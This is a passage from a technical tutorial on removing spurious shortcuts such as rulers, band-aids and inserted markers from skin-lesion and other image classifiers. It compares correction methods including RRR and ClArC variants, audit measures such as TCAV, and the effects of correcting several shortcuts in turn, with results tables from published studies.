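RRR was the best correction for the VGG-16 and the vision transformer, and RR-ClArC was clearly the best for the ResNet50. Even with the best correction for each model, the VGG-16 lost 9 points when the circle was present, the ResNet50 lost 10, and the vision transformer lost 18.

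The penalty on pixels (RRR) affected the two convolutional networks very differently. With true masks, it cut the share of relevance on the circle from 45% to 5% in the VGG-16 but only from 55% to 53% in the ResNet50, although the team had tuned the penalty separately for each network. The results don't explain the difference, but they show that the type of artifact alone isn't enough to predict which method will work.

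In the VGG-16, computed masks worked about as well as true ones, with scores of 0.70 to 0.73 on the poisoned images, even though the computed masks mainly covered the border of the circle. In the ResNet50, scores were 7 or 8 points lower with computed masks than with true ones.

In the vision transformer, the methods based on a CAV had almost no effect on accuracy, even though RR-ClArC reduced the measured sensitivity along the CAV to zero. The CAV probably captured only part of the circle's effect on the network. RRR helped much more, but the team used true masks. For a real artifact in a vision transformer, the masks would have to come from the coarser superpixel method.

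The ranking also changes with the artifact. Dreyer and colleagues hid a text message in the lowest bits of skin images' pixel values, which spreads a barely visible signal over the whole picture. The table gives percent accuracy on images with the message.

| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 56.8 | 62.9 |
| RRR | 42.8 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| P-ClArC | 49.0 | 59.9 | 29.6 |
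| A-ClArC | 49.5 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| RR-ClArC | 57.0 | 71.2 | 75.6 |

Here RR-ClArC performed best on all three networks, including the VGG-16, where RRR had done better on the circle. RRR's weaker result is expected, because its masks had to cover the full image, including the lesion.

### Collateral damage

P-ClArC cut the VGG-16's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.42 on the original images, which had no inserted circle to correct for. Pahde and colleagues attribute such drops to *collateral damage*, meaning that the correction also removes valid features that share a direction with the artifact.

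This happens because the projection formula moves clean images to their average artifact score, which changes them little only if their scores are already close to that average. In the toy example, a clean image with a pale lesion might have activations (1, 1) and a score of 1.4. The correction turns it into (0.52, 0.36), removing evidence about the lesion. An image with activations (0, 0) becomes (0.36, 0.48), so the correction adds a trace of ruler to an image that had none.

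Bareeva and colleagues found that the assumption doesn't hold on ISIC 2019. Clean images varied considerably along the CAV for reflections, and those with pale skin or white patches scored high on it. The CAVs for band-aids, skin markers and reflections also overlapped with the directions that distinguish the lesion classes, so suppressing any of them can change the diagnosis of a clean image.

The damage can grow with each artifact. In a test with computer-generated birds, suppressing ten artifacts at once reduced a VGG-16's accuracy on clean images from 91.8% to 4.6%. Overlapping CAVs also make it unsafe to apply one projection after another, because the second can bring back part of what the first removed. The team's version for several artifacts removes them together. With the CAVs as the columns of a matrix $V$, it is

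$$a'(x) = a(x) - V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}\big(a(x) - \bar a_-\big)$$

Here $\bar a_-$ is the average over images that contain none of the artifacts.

### Correcting only when needed

Reactive correction limits the damage by leaving most images uncorrected. The model first makes an ordinary prediction, and then an expert or a fixed rule is used to decide whether to correct it. The rule can depend on the predicted class, on whether a detector finds the artifact, or on whether the artifact was relevant to the prediction. To correct a prediction, the network recomputes the layers after the CAV's layer with the edited activations.

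In the circle experiment, the reactive version kept the VGG-16's accuracy on the original images at 0.84, compared with 0.42 when the correction applied to every image. On images with a circle, the two versions had almost the same accuracy (0.59 for the reactive version and 0.58 for the other).

Bareeva and colleagues compared several rules on ISIC 2019 while correcting for band-aids, skin markers and reflections together. Each cell gives percent accuracy on clean images, then on test images with a pasted reflection.

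| When the correction applies | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| Always | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| The model predicts a class linked to the artifact | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| A detector finds the artifact | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Both | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

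Every reactive rule protected the clean images far better than constant correction did, but reactive correction sometimes fails to start. On images with reflections, the detector rule raised the VGG-16's accuracy only from 20.1% to 27.6%, while constant correction raised it to 56.8%. The team notes that its detectors were not always accurate.

The simplest rule, based on the predicted class, needs no detector and did best on reflections in two of the three networks. For band-aids, the rule would cover every prediction of "mole", including any melanoma the model mislabels because of a band-aid. It would also cover correctly labeled moles, so accuracy on moles needs monitoring.

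Even with reactive correction, the projection can remove valid evidence from images that contain the artifact. P-ClArC also gives the network no chance to learn a better strategy in place of the shortcut. Pahde and colleagues offer this as the reason for its limited accuracy on images with a circle.

### Penalty strength

If $\lambda$ is too small, the penalty has no effect. As $\lambda$ grows, accuracy on affected images improves until the penalty starts to damage valid features, and then accuracy falls. Dreyer and colleagues expect a strong penalty to do more harm when the CAV is inaccurate or overlaps with useful features.

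There is no standard value. In the circle experiment, Pahde and colleagues searched from 10 to 5 × 10⁹ for RRR and up to 5 × 10¹² for RR-ClArC. These are the values they selected:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR, true masks | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10⁴ |
| RR-ClArC | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁹ | 10 |

Suitable values of $\lambda$ depend on the size of the gradients, which differs between networks. For RR-ClArC, they also depend on the length of the CAV. Doubling the length quadruples the penalty, so a value of $\lambda$ from another project is of little use unless both teams scale their CAVs the same way.

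The choice of validation images matters as much as the range. Delzer and Bender found tuning unreliable when the validation set had few images that break the link between artifact and label. With band-aids, tuning on ordinary validation accuracy would lead to a weak penalty, because the shortcut gives correct answers. It would be sensible to paste band-aids into validation images of every class and choose the $\lambda$ that works well on both the original and the altered versions. The poisoned test set should use different band-aid cutouts so the final check is independent of the tuning.

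### Which layers to train

RR-ClArC requires freezing every layer up to and including the CAV's layer. If those layers changed, the artifact's direction could change too, and the penalty would keep acting on the old one. The same applies to any fine-tuning after a P-ClArC projection.

Freezing makes the choice of layer a compromise. A CAV in a late layer usually represents a ruler more cleanly than one in an earlier layer, but it leaves fewer layers free to learn something else. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer throughout and call the best choice an open question. A team can try two or three layers and compare accuracy on poisoned validation images.

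Fine-tuning can update too little of the network. In the 2023 experiments, for example, Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned only the last dense layers of networks that had learned to rely on the words "Clever Hans" in melanoma images. The table gives the networks' accuracy, in percent, when every test image contained the words.

| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 35.6 | 30.2 |
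| RRR | 32.4 | 75.7 | 65.9 |
| CDEP | 18.9 | 59.4 | – |
| P-ClArC | 19.1 | 34.4 | 29.8 |
| A-ClArC | 21.0 | 45.3 | 79.4 |

In the VGG-16, only RRR made a noticeable difference, and it still left the model wrong on two thirds of the images. Pahde and colleagues conclude that the signal from the text was too strong for the last layers to learn another strategy. Those layers can only reweight the features they receive, so if the text dominates these features, no new weighting will recover the diagnosis. Training only the last layers is still a reasonable first attempt, because it takes little compute and worked much better in the other two networks. If accuracy on poisoned images stays low, the next step is to train more layers.

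Dreyer and colleagues also measured how much time each method adds to fine-tuning a VGG-16. A-ClArC added none. RR-ClArC took about 20% longer than ordinary fine-tuning because it needs an extra backward pass to the CAV's layer. RRR took about 73% longer because its extra pass has to reach the input pixels.

### Selection guide

Because results vary so much between networks, it makes sense to try at least two methods on the same validation images. The table gives suggested starting points.

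| Situation | Start with | If it fails, or what to check |
|---|---|---|
| The artifact has a clear outline and the masks look right | RRR | Try RR-ClArC, especially in a ResNet |
| The artifact is diffuse, such as a color cast | RR-ClArC | Try A-ClArC, or fit the CAV in another layer |
| The feature is valid evidence for another class | RRR or RR-ClArC, limited to the affected class | Check the accuracy of the other class |
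| The model is a vision transformer | RRR | Inspect the masks, since superpixels can include skin or lesion |
| The team can't train the model | Reactive P-ClArC | Check how often the rule misses affected images |
| The artifact occurs in every class and retraining is affordable | Rebalancing, with disentanglement if possible | Check that each combination has enough distinct images |
| The artifact occurs in only one class, like band-aids | RRR or RR-ClArC | Generate the missing combination, as CFKD does |
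| Tuning the last layers leaves the shortcut in place | The same penalty with more layers free | For RR-ClArC, this means an earlier CAV |

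## Auditing the corrected model

After correcting a model for rulers, a team audits it with six checks to find out whether rulers still affect its diagnoses and whether the correction did any harm.

| Check | How to run it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean accuracy | Test on unaltered images, class by class | A class loses accuracy, especially melanoma |
| 2. Poisoned accuracy | Test on images of every class with the artifact inserted | Predictions still shift toward the class the artifact goes with |
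| 3. Artifact relevance | Measure the share of attribution on the artifact | The share stays far above the artifact's share of the image area |
| 4. Concept sensitivity | Measure how the class score responds to a small step along the CAV | The score still responds strongly, or in the same direction for most images |
| 5. Subgroup results | Compute accuracy for each combination of diagnosis and artifact | One group does much worse than the average |
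| 6. Fresh search | Repeat the search for suspicious behavior on the corrected model | The old artifact reappears, or a new one turns up |

Pahde and colleagues compare their corrected networks with a copy of the original model that they fine-tuned without correction. Extra training can change a model by itself, so a comparison with the original model would not isolate the effect of the correction.

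It is best to report clean and poisoned accuracy separately, because the gap between them can shrink when clean accuracy falls. In the 2023 band-aid experiment, RRR cut the VGG-16's gap from 8.6 points to 3.6. But 2.1 points of that 5-point reduction came from a drop in accuracy on the original images, from 80.1% to 78.0%.

### Artifact relevance and TCAV

Artifact relevance needs a heatmap and a mask. If $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$, and $m_p$ is 1 on the artifact and 0 elsewhere, one way to write it is

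$$A(x) = \frac{\sum_p m_p\,|R_p|}{\sum_p |R_p|}$$

Taking absolute values keeps evidence for and against the class from canceling out. If the absolute values in a heatmap add up to 20 and those on the ruler add up to 5, the artifact relevance is 25%. Teams should state how they treat negative relevance, since dropping it can change the percentage.

This number has no universal target. If a ruler covers 10% of the image, evenly spread attribution would put about 10% on it, so a share of 12% is less worrying than it would be for a ruler that covers 1%.

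Concept sensitivity uses the CAV instead of a mask. The sensitivity of one image is the same product that RR-ClArC penalizes,

$$S(x) = \nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h$$

and the TCAV score is the share of images with the artifact for which it is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_{\text{art}} : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_{\text{art}}|}$$

A TCAV score above 0.5 means that the artifact raises the class score for most images, and a score below 0.5 means that it lowers it for most. (The appendix of the 2025 paper says the reverse, but its formula supports this reading.) Pahde and colleagues report the distance from 0.5. For example, if the melanoma score rises along the CAV for 168 of 200 images with a black circle, TCAV is 0.84 and the distance is 0.34, which is the value they measured in the uncorrected VGG-16.

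TCAV counts only the sign of the sensitivity, as Dreyer and colleagues point out, and this can be misleading. In their experiment on everyday photographs, a timestamp lowered a VGG-16's accuracy by about 25 points and a ResNet-18's by about 14, yet TCAV was 0.63 for the VGG-16 and 1.00 for the ResNet-18. The score made the network that lost less accuracy look far more dependent on the timestamp. A model with a sensitivity of exactly 0 on every image would also have a TCAV of 0, which is as far from 0.5 as possible. An audit should therefore also include the size of $S(x)$.

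### When the measures disagree

Three of the published corrections show why a team needs more than one measure. Each arrow runs from the uncorrected to the corrected model.

| Model, correction and artifact | Behavior with the artifact present | Artifact relevance | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC, inserted text | F1 38.8 → 72.4 | 63.9% → 65.6% | – |
| Vision transformer, RR-ClArC, black circle | Accuracy 0.27 → 0.31 | 16% → 14% | Size: 1.47 → 0.00 |
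| ECG network, RRR, static noise | False positives 0.43 → 0.32 | 48% → 57% | Distance from 0.5: 0.06 → 0.06 |

**F1 can improve while the heatmap barely changes.** F1 combines the share of a class's images that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. A-ClArC nearly doubled the EfficientNet-B0's F1 on images with the words "Clever Hans", but the text's share of the relevance barely moved. On the same network, RRR cut that share to 24.6% but reached a lower F1 than A-ClArC, 65.8, so a team that looked only at heatmaps would have picked RRR.

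Pahde and colleagues suggest that A-ClArC encourages the model to develop other strategies without directly penalizing its use of the artifact. For example, the text could still raise the scores, but by the same amount for every class. Suppose an image scores 3 for mole and 2 for melanoma, and the text adds 4 to both. The model still predicts a mole, by 7 to 6, but the text accounts for 4/7 of the winning score. A team can test for this by inserting the text and recording the change in every class score.

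*Feature salience* (2026) offers another possible reason. It argues that explanations depend on how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. Neither reason can be a complete explanation, because A-ClArC did reduce the relevance of inserted text on hand X-rays, from 69.1% to 24.7% in the same type of network.

**Lower sensitivity without better accuracy.** The vision transformer's result probably reflects a CAV that captured only part of the circle's effect. Something similar happened with timestamps on endoscopy images, where RR-ClArC cut sensitivity from 0.45 to 0.00 but accuracy on poisoned images stayed at 0.42. RRR worked better on the circle, even though the model remained somewhat sensitive to it (0.24).

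An incomplete CAV can hide a model's dependence on an artifact. Suppose the CAV is (1, 0), and the melanoma score doesn't depend on the first channel but rises by 2 for each unit of the second. The sensitivity is 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. If inserting the circle changes the activations by (3, 4), the score still rises by 3 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8. A stronger penalty would not help, because the sensitivity along this CAV is already zero.

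In the ECG network, RRR reduced false alarms for hypertrophy even though the share of relevance on the noise went up. The experiment doesn't establish why, but the measurement may be part of the reason. The team counted all relevance in the first second of the recording, including relevance on the eleven other leads, which show ordinary heart activity then. A share can also rise while the amount falls. If the relevance in that second drops from 4.8 out of 10 to 2.85 out of 5, the share rises from 48% to 57%. Finally, RRR penalizes gradients, whereas the team measured relevance with LRP, so a change in the gradients may not appear in the LRP scores.

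TCAV was no more reliable here. P-ClArC reduced the false alarms from 0.43 to 0.02, but the TCAV score's distance from 0.5 rose from 0.06 to 0.10.

When the measures conflict, the model's behavior on images with the artifact should count most, because wrong diagnoses harm patients. Relevance and sensitivity are more useful for working out why a correction failed.

### Penalties that change only the explanation

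Recent studies suggest that such conflicts are common when training targets the explanation itself. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared several ways of training models with regions marked as the correct evidence. Penalizing the explanation mainly made heatmaps match the marked regions, with weaker and less consistent gains in robustness. Using the marked regions to create extra training data changed the models' behavior more directly, as long as the shortcut could be separated from the object.

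The same study measured fidelity, which tests whether changing the pixels a heatmap highlights changes the prediction. Fidelity sometimes fell even when every other measure indicated a successful correction, so it isn't a conclusive test either.

*From Attribution to Action* (2025) reports a more favorable result, in which training predictions and explanations together improved both the explanations and performance on images from a different domain. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) also trains with attributions but does not treat a better match with human expectations as proof that the model will be reliable in use.

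*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) explains how a penalty on gradients can miss a shortcut. A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to an image. Suppose a network adds 4 to the melanoma score whenever the contrast of a ruler exceeds some threshold. If the ruler is clearly visible, a slight change in contrast doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0. It is also 0 if there is no ruler. RRR would therefore not penalize the shortcut, although inserting a ruler changes the score by 4.

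Their alternative penalizes the largest gradient found anywhere near the image when only the masked pixels change:

$$\max_{\|\xi\| < \epsilon} \big\| m \circ \nabla_x f(x + m \circ \xi) \big\|_2$$

Here $\xi$ is a change to the pixels and $\epsilon$ limits its size. Finding the true maximum is impractical for large networks, so one version tries random changes and keeps the worst. On ISIC images, the team measured average accuracy across groups and accuracy in the worst group:

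| Training | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| RRR | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| Largest gradient among random changes | 87.3% | 78.2% |

RRR improved performance on the worst group but lowered the average by almost 10 points. Ghitu and colleagues found that the method had made the network insensitive to both the masked and unmasked regions. A low gradient on the artifact is therefore a good sign only if the model still responds to the lesion.

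### Circular evaluation

An audit can also go wrong by reusing the CAV from the correction. RR-ClArC minimizes the square of $S(x)$, and TCAV then counts how often the same $S(x)$ is positive. If the CAV points in the wrong direction, the correction suppresses that direction and the audit shows only that it was suppressed.

A heatmap of the CAV cannot rule this out. Dreyer and colleagues found that CAVs from several methods highlighted inserted artifacts about equally well, but differed greatly in how closely they matched the true direction. In a VGG-16, the match with the average change in activations (1 is perfect) was above 0.9 for Pattern-CAVs and below 0.6 for the classifier-based ones. A better check is to insert the artifact into new images, record the average change in activations, and measure sensitivity along that direction.

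Masks create the same problem. In the 2023 cycle, the computed masks determine which pixels RRR penalizes, supply the cutouts for the poisoned test set, and define the area where artifact relevance is measured. If they consistently miss the transparent end of a ruler, all three steps will miss it. Outlining artifacts by hand on a few dozen test images provides an independent check with modest effort.

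Tuning can also skew the audit, even when the test images are separate. Pahde and colleagues tuned and tested on the same kind of black circle, so the results don't show how the corrected networks would handle a different one. For rulers, a team could tune on some designs and keep others for the final test, since Winkler and colleagues found that scale bars from different manufacturers can have very different effects.

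Pasted artifacts that cover part of the lesion make a corrected model look worse than it is, so the plain-patch test from the confirmation step is worth repeating. In the band-aid experiment, some of the 3.6-point gap that remained after RRR may come from band-aids covering the lesions, and no correction could remove that part.

A final control is to repeat the correction with arbitrary masks. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) did this on handwritten digits with a misleading square in the corner. With correct masks, RRR improved test accuracy by 19.9 points and CDEP by 18.2 points. With arbitrary masks, RRR gained only 3.3 points, but CDEP still gained 17.8. CDEP's improvement in that experiment therefore depended little on whether the masks marked the artifact.

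### Independent evidence

#### A different attribution method

The same study used three methods to measure how much attribution fell on the colored patches in ISIC 2019 images. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from a late layer, and LIME hides parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes. Scores are percentages, and lower is better.

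| Correction | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 | 88.4 |
| RRR with integrated gradients | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 | 88.1 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 | 88.4 |
| CDEP | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 | 87.9 |

RRR with Grad-CAM looks nearly perfect when Grad-CAM is also used to evaluate it, but about a third of LIME's attribution still fell on the patches. CDEP improved when measured with two of the attribution methods and got slightly worse when measured with the third. A team that corrects a model with one method should audit it with at least one other, preferably one that changes the image instead of relying on gradients.

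The accuracy column can't show whether the models still depend on the patches, because the test images come from the same collection as the training images.

#### Groups balanced by artifact

Subgroup results can expose this kind of dependence without pasting anything into the images. For rulers, the groups would be melanomas and benign lesions, each with and without a ruler. Dreyer and colleagues ran a similar test on real images for a model that judged hair color partly by whether the person wore a collar. On photographs with collars, a VGG-16 scored 82.8% before correction and 92.6% after RR-ClArC, close to its 93.6% on the full test set.

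Müller and Berens went further and tested models on data with the correlation reversed. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, using data in which the diagnosis matched the patient's sex in a fixed way 95% of the time. They then tested the networks on a balanced set, which had no such link, and on an inverted set. The table gives AUC for the diagnosis. The last column shows how often a simple classifier correctly predicted the patient's sex from the internal features meant for the diagnosis, where chance is 50%.

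| Training | Original | Balanced | Inverted | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Rebalancing and disentanglement | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

The standard network had the same AUC on the original and balanced sets, and only the inverted set showed how badly it could fail. The two corrected networks performed almost equally well, although one retained much more information about sex. A network can represent information without using it, so this doesn't prove that the network depends on sex. But it is a reason to retest the model after any fine-tuning, since further training could bring the shortcut back.

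For band-aids, the melanoma group is empty, so the team must either paste them in or find such images elsewhere.

#### Data from another site

Images from another hospital can supply groups missing from the original data and realistic versions of the artifact. They test the correction only if the artifact occurs there and its correlation with the label differs from that in the original data. Images from a clinic that never photographs rulers can show whether the model has come to depend on them, but not whether a ruler still causes false alarms.

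The team should also run the uncorrected model on the new images. If both models lose the same amount of accuracy, the cause is probably something other than the artifact, such as different cameras or patients. If only the uncorrected model fails on images with rulers, that is strong evidence that the correction worked. Müller and Berens drew their test images from the same collections as their training images, so even their inverted set can't replace this test.

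### Searching again

The last check repeats the search from step 1, but an empty result doesn't show that the model ignores the artifact. When Pahde and colleagues corrected a VGG-16 for skin markers and then band-aids, the separate SpRAy cluster of band-aid images disappeared. Yet band-aids still received 16.8% of the relevance, down from 45.5%, and pasting them into images lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 74.6%. Once the band-aid is only one influence among several, the affected images can blend into other clusters.

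It therefore makes sense to mark the known band-aid images in the new plot and see where they are now. If they still lie close together inside a larger group, PCX may show whether the model uses the same strategy for them. The team should also fit a new CAV if the correction changed the CAV's layer or any layer before it.

The search should cover every class again, because a correction can expose or even strengthen reliance on something else. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, a heatmap of a network corrected with RRR to ignore colored patches highlighted the dark corners of a skin image, an artifact the researchers had not been looking for.

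## How many rounds are needed

If the new search finds another artifact, another round begins. Passes through the annotation loop don't count as rounds, because they improve the labels and the CAV but leave the model unchanged. A team that checks six batches of ruler images and then fine-tunes the network once has completed six passes and one round.

### Three rounds on one network

Pahde and colleagues ran three rounds on a VGG-16 trained on ISIC 2019, using RRR, the penalty on sensitivity to masked pixels. They corrected for skin markers, then band-aids, then rulers. To keep the network from relearning an earlier artifact, they left its penalty in place, so the loss in round $r$ was

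$$\mathcal{L}^{(r)} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \sum_{i=1}^{r} \lambda_i\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR}}^{(i)}$$

where $i$ numbers the artifacts in the order of correction. The table gives percentages, always for marker / band-aid / ruler.

| Corrected so far | Artifact relevance | F1 with the artifact pasted in | F1 on original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4 / 45.5 / 24.2 | 61.3 / 59.7 / 60.5 | 73.9 |
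| Marker | 13.1 / 35.0 / 21.3 | 61.6 / 61.0 / 60.7 | 73.8 |
| Marker, band-aid | 12.8 / 16.8 / 16.8 | 61.5 / 63.6 / 61.1 | 73.9 |
| All three | 14.6 / 15.7 / 8.5 | 62.0 / 63.4 / 64.0 | 74.0 |

The first round targeted skin markers but had a larger effect on band-aids. Relevance fell by 10.5 points on band-aids and 5.3 on markers, while F1 rose by 1.3 points on images with band-aids and 0.3 on images with markers. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the network represents the artifacts with overlapping features, so a penalty on one also weakens the others. In round three, relevance on skin markers rose from 12.8% to 14.6%, although F1 on images with markers did not fall. Changes this small are hard to interpret because the team does not report how much the results vary between runs.

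The three penalties barely lowered accuracy on the original images, but they left much of the artifacts' effect uncorrected. After round three, accuracy was 79.9% on the original images, 72.4% with a marker pasted in, 74.5% with a band-aid and 71.8% with a ruler. The gap between original images and those with markers had shrunk only from 8.3 points to 7.5, though part of that gap may come from markers covering the lesions.

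The experiment doesn't show how many rounds a team should expect. Pahde and colleagues ran three because they had found all three artifacts before round one and chose to correct one per round. They did show that later corrections need not undo earlier ones. They saw no new biases emerge, but warn that this could happen if a team retrains more of the network.

### When correcting one shortcut strengthens another

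Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), however, found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that training against one shortcut often makes a network rely more on another. They built UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures with a car in the center, a scene behind it and an object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both are mismatched in only 0.25% of the images (0.05 × 0.05).

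The table shows results for a ResNet50. The first column of numbers is accuracy on images with the same mix as in training, and the others show how many points accuracy changes when the background, the object or both don't match the car. Group DRO trains on whichever group the model handles worst, and DFR refits only the last layer.

| Method | Shortcut labels used in training | Accuracy | Background | Object | Both |
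|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| DFR | Background | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| DFR | Object | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

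When Group DRO had labels only for the background, it nearly removed the background problem but more than doubled the loss from a mismatched object. With labels only for the object, the reverse happened. DFR, which trains only the last layer, had a similar but much weaker side effect. This may help explain why the skin-lesion network did not get worse on other artifacts, since Pahde and colleagues also trained only its last layers. But DFR corrected the labeled shortcut less well too, so training fewer layers has a drawback.

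Li and colleagues also looked at shortcuts that occur naturally in ImageNet, including the watermark on pictures of cartons. They created ImageNet-W by placing a similar watermark on every validation image, which cut a ResNet50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then refitted the last layer on images with altered textures. The network relied less on texture, but the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. Those 6 extra points are three of the 50 carton images in the validation set, so this is weaker evidence than UrbanCars.

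Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several last layers on top of shared features. One layer learns from unaltered images, and each of the others from images altered to counter one shortcut, for example by swapping the background. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image most resembles, and its output determines how much weight each layer gets. On ImageNet, this reduced reliance on watermarks, texture and backgrounds at the same time. A single last layer trained on all the alterations did worse on most measures.

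The method needs no shortcut labels, but the team must know every shortcut and have a way to alter it, so it can't replace the search for shortcuts. It has also had little independent testing. In *VB-Mitigator*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) compared 12 other methods on Waterbirds, which has one shortcut, and UrbanCars, which has two. Several did well on Waterbirds and poorly on UrbanCars. Learning from Failure reached 94.4% on the worst group in Waterbirds but only 46.9% in UrbanCars. MAVias, which describes possible biases in words and penalizes them together, still reached 80.8% in UrbanCars.

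### Why one group can get worse while the worst case improves

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model in which the valid evidence has strength $s_c$ and each shortcut $j$ has strength $s_j$. The margin for an image is

$$M = s_c + \sum_{j \in A} s_j - \sum_{j \in B} s_j$$

Here $A$ contains the uncorrected shortcuts that point to the right class, and $B$ contains those that point to the wrong one. The model is right if $M$ is above zero. Correcting a shortcut removes it from both sums.

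Suppose the lesion has strength 2, the ruler 1.5 and ink 3, and the model treats a missing ruler or missing ink as a sign that a lesion is benign. These are the margins for three melanomas:

| Melanoma with | No correction | Ruler corrected | Ink corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler, no ink | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Ink, no ruler | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Neither | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |

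Correcting the ruler makes the model miss the first melanoma, because the ruler had been making up for the missing ink. The worst case still improves, from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that, in general, each further correction in the model can hurt particular groups but never lowers accuracy in the worst one. This fits the results on UrbanCars, where Li and colleagues tested four methods with labels for only one shortcut. In all eight combinations, the loss shrank for cars with both cues mismatched.

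The example also shows that the number of rounds can depend on the order of the corrections. Correcting ink first makes every margin positive after one round, while starting with the ruler takes two. In general, the model is right on every group once the valid evidence outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together, $s_c > \sum_j s_j$, so correcting the strongest shortcuts first takes the fewest rounds. A team can estimate each shortcut's strength by inserting the artifact and measuring how much the class score changes. Pahde and colleagues began with skin markers, which had the least relevance of the three, and did not try another order.

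In the model, a correction removes a shortcut completely, which the RRR penalties did not do. Alavi therefore also tested deep networks, correcting them by training on edited images. One task was to tell cats from dogs in photographs with four inserted shortcuts. Correcting all four raised accuracy in the worst group from 0% to 70.9%. Before then, though, correcting a shortcut that had been helping lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points in groups where another shortcut still favored the wrong class.

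The side effect was milder on composite bird photographs where the background and a watermark served as shortcuts. Correcting for the background raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting for both raised accuracy in the worst group to 98.2%.

Alavi also tested on UrbanCars. Training on exact edits of both cues raised accuracy in the worst group from 20.0% to 94.1%, but training on edits made with an image generator raised it to only 72.0%. UrbanCars pictures are composites, so exact edits are easy, while a band-aid in a real photograph has to be painted out or pasted in. Alavi does not list Last Layer Ensemble among the baselines, so the evidence for it still comes from the experiments by Li and colleagues.

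Group DRO, one of the other methods in the comparison, reached 80.5% on UrbanCars in Alavi's tests but 20.0% in those of Sarridis and colleagues. A gap that large probably comes from differences in training settings, so a poor score in one benchmark is weak evidence against a method.

### Correcting together or in turn

When a team already knows of several artifacts, the evidence supports correcting them together. In UrbanCars, using labels for both cues prevented the trade-off that occurred with labels for only one. However, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 97.6% to 91.6% with Group DRO and to 71.1% with a method that discards images until the groups are balanced.

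Ghitu and colleagues, whose correction penalizes the largest gradient near an image, concede that reducing only some shortcuts can strengthen others. They argue that the main difficulty is finding the shortcuts and getting masks for them. That seems right for known artifacts. A team with masks for markers, band-aids and rulers can penalize all three from the start, but this doesn't help with an artifact that nobody has found.

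Correcting artifacts one at a time is close to correcting them together if the earlier penalties stay in place. By round three, Pahde and colleagues were training against all three artifacts at once. They did not compare this with a single joint correction, so it is unclear whether the two extra rounds of fine-tuning improved the result. Correcting one at a time does let the team see which penalty caused a loss of accuracy.

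Mistakes in edited training images are another reason to finish a correction. In the bird photographs, Alavi deliberately pasted the wrong bird into some images while keeping the old label. With only the background corrected, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the images were wrong. With both shortcuts corrected, worst-group accuracy was still 85.9% when 10% were wrong. A similar mistake in skin-lesion images would be an edit that removes a ruler but also changes the melanoma's border.

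The advice doesn't apply to projection, because its collateral damage can grow with each artifact. In the test with ten bird artifacts, Bareeva and colleagues avoided any loss of clean accuracy in the VGG-16 by applying the correction only when the model predicted the class linked to the artifacts.

Later rounds are still needed for artifacts that the first search misses. In one of Alavi's runs on the bird photographs, an automatic search found the watermark only after the background had been dealt with. Li and colleagues saw something similar in methods that guess the shortcut from a partly trained network's mistakes. After one pass through the data, the network relied mostly on the background, so the guesses reflected the background. Correcting for it made the object problem worse. After two passes, the network relied mostly on the object, and the correction made the background problem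 worse.

### Repeated feedback on prototype networks

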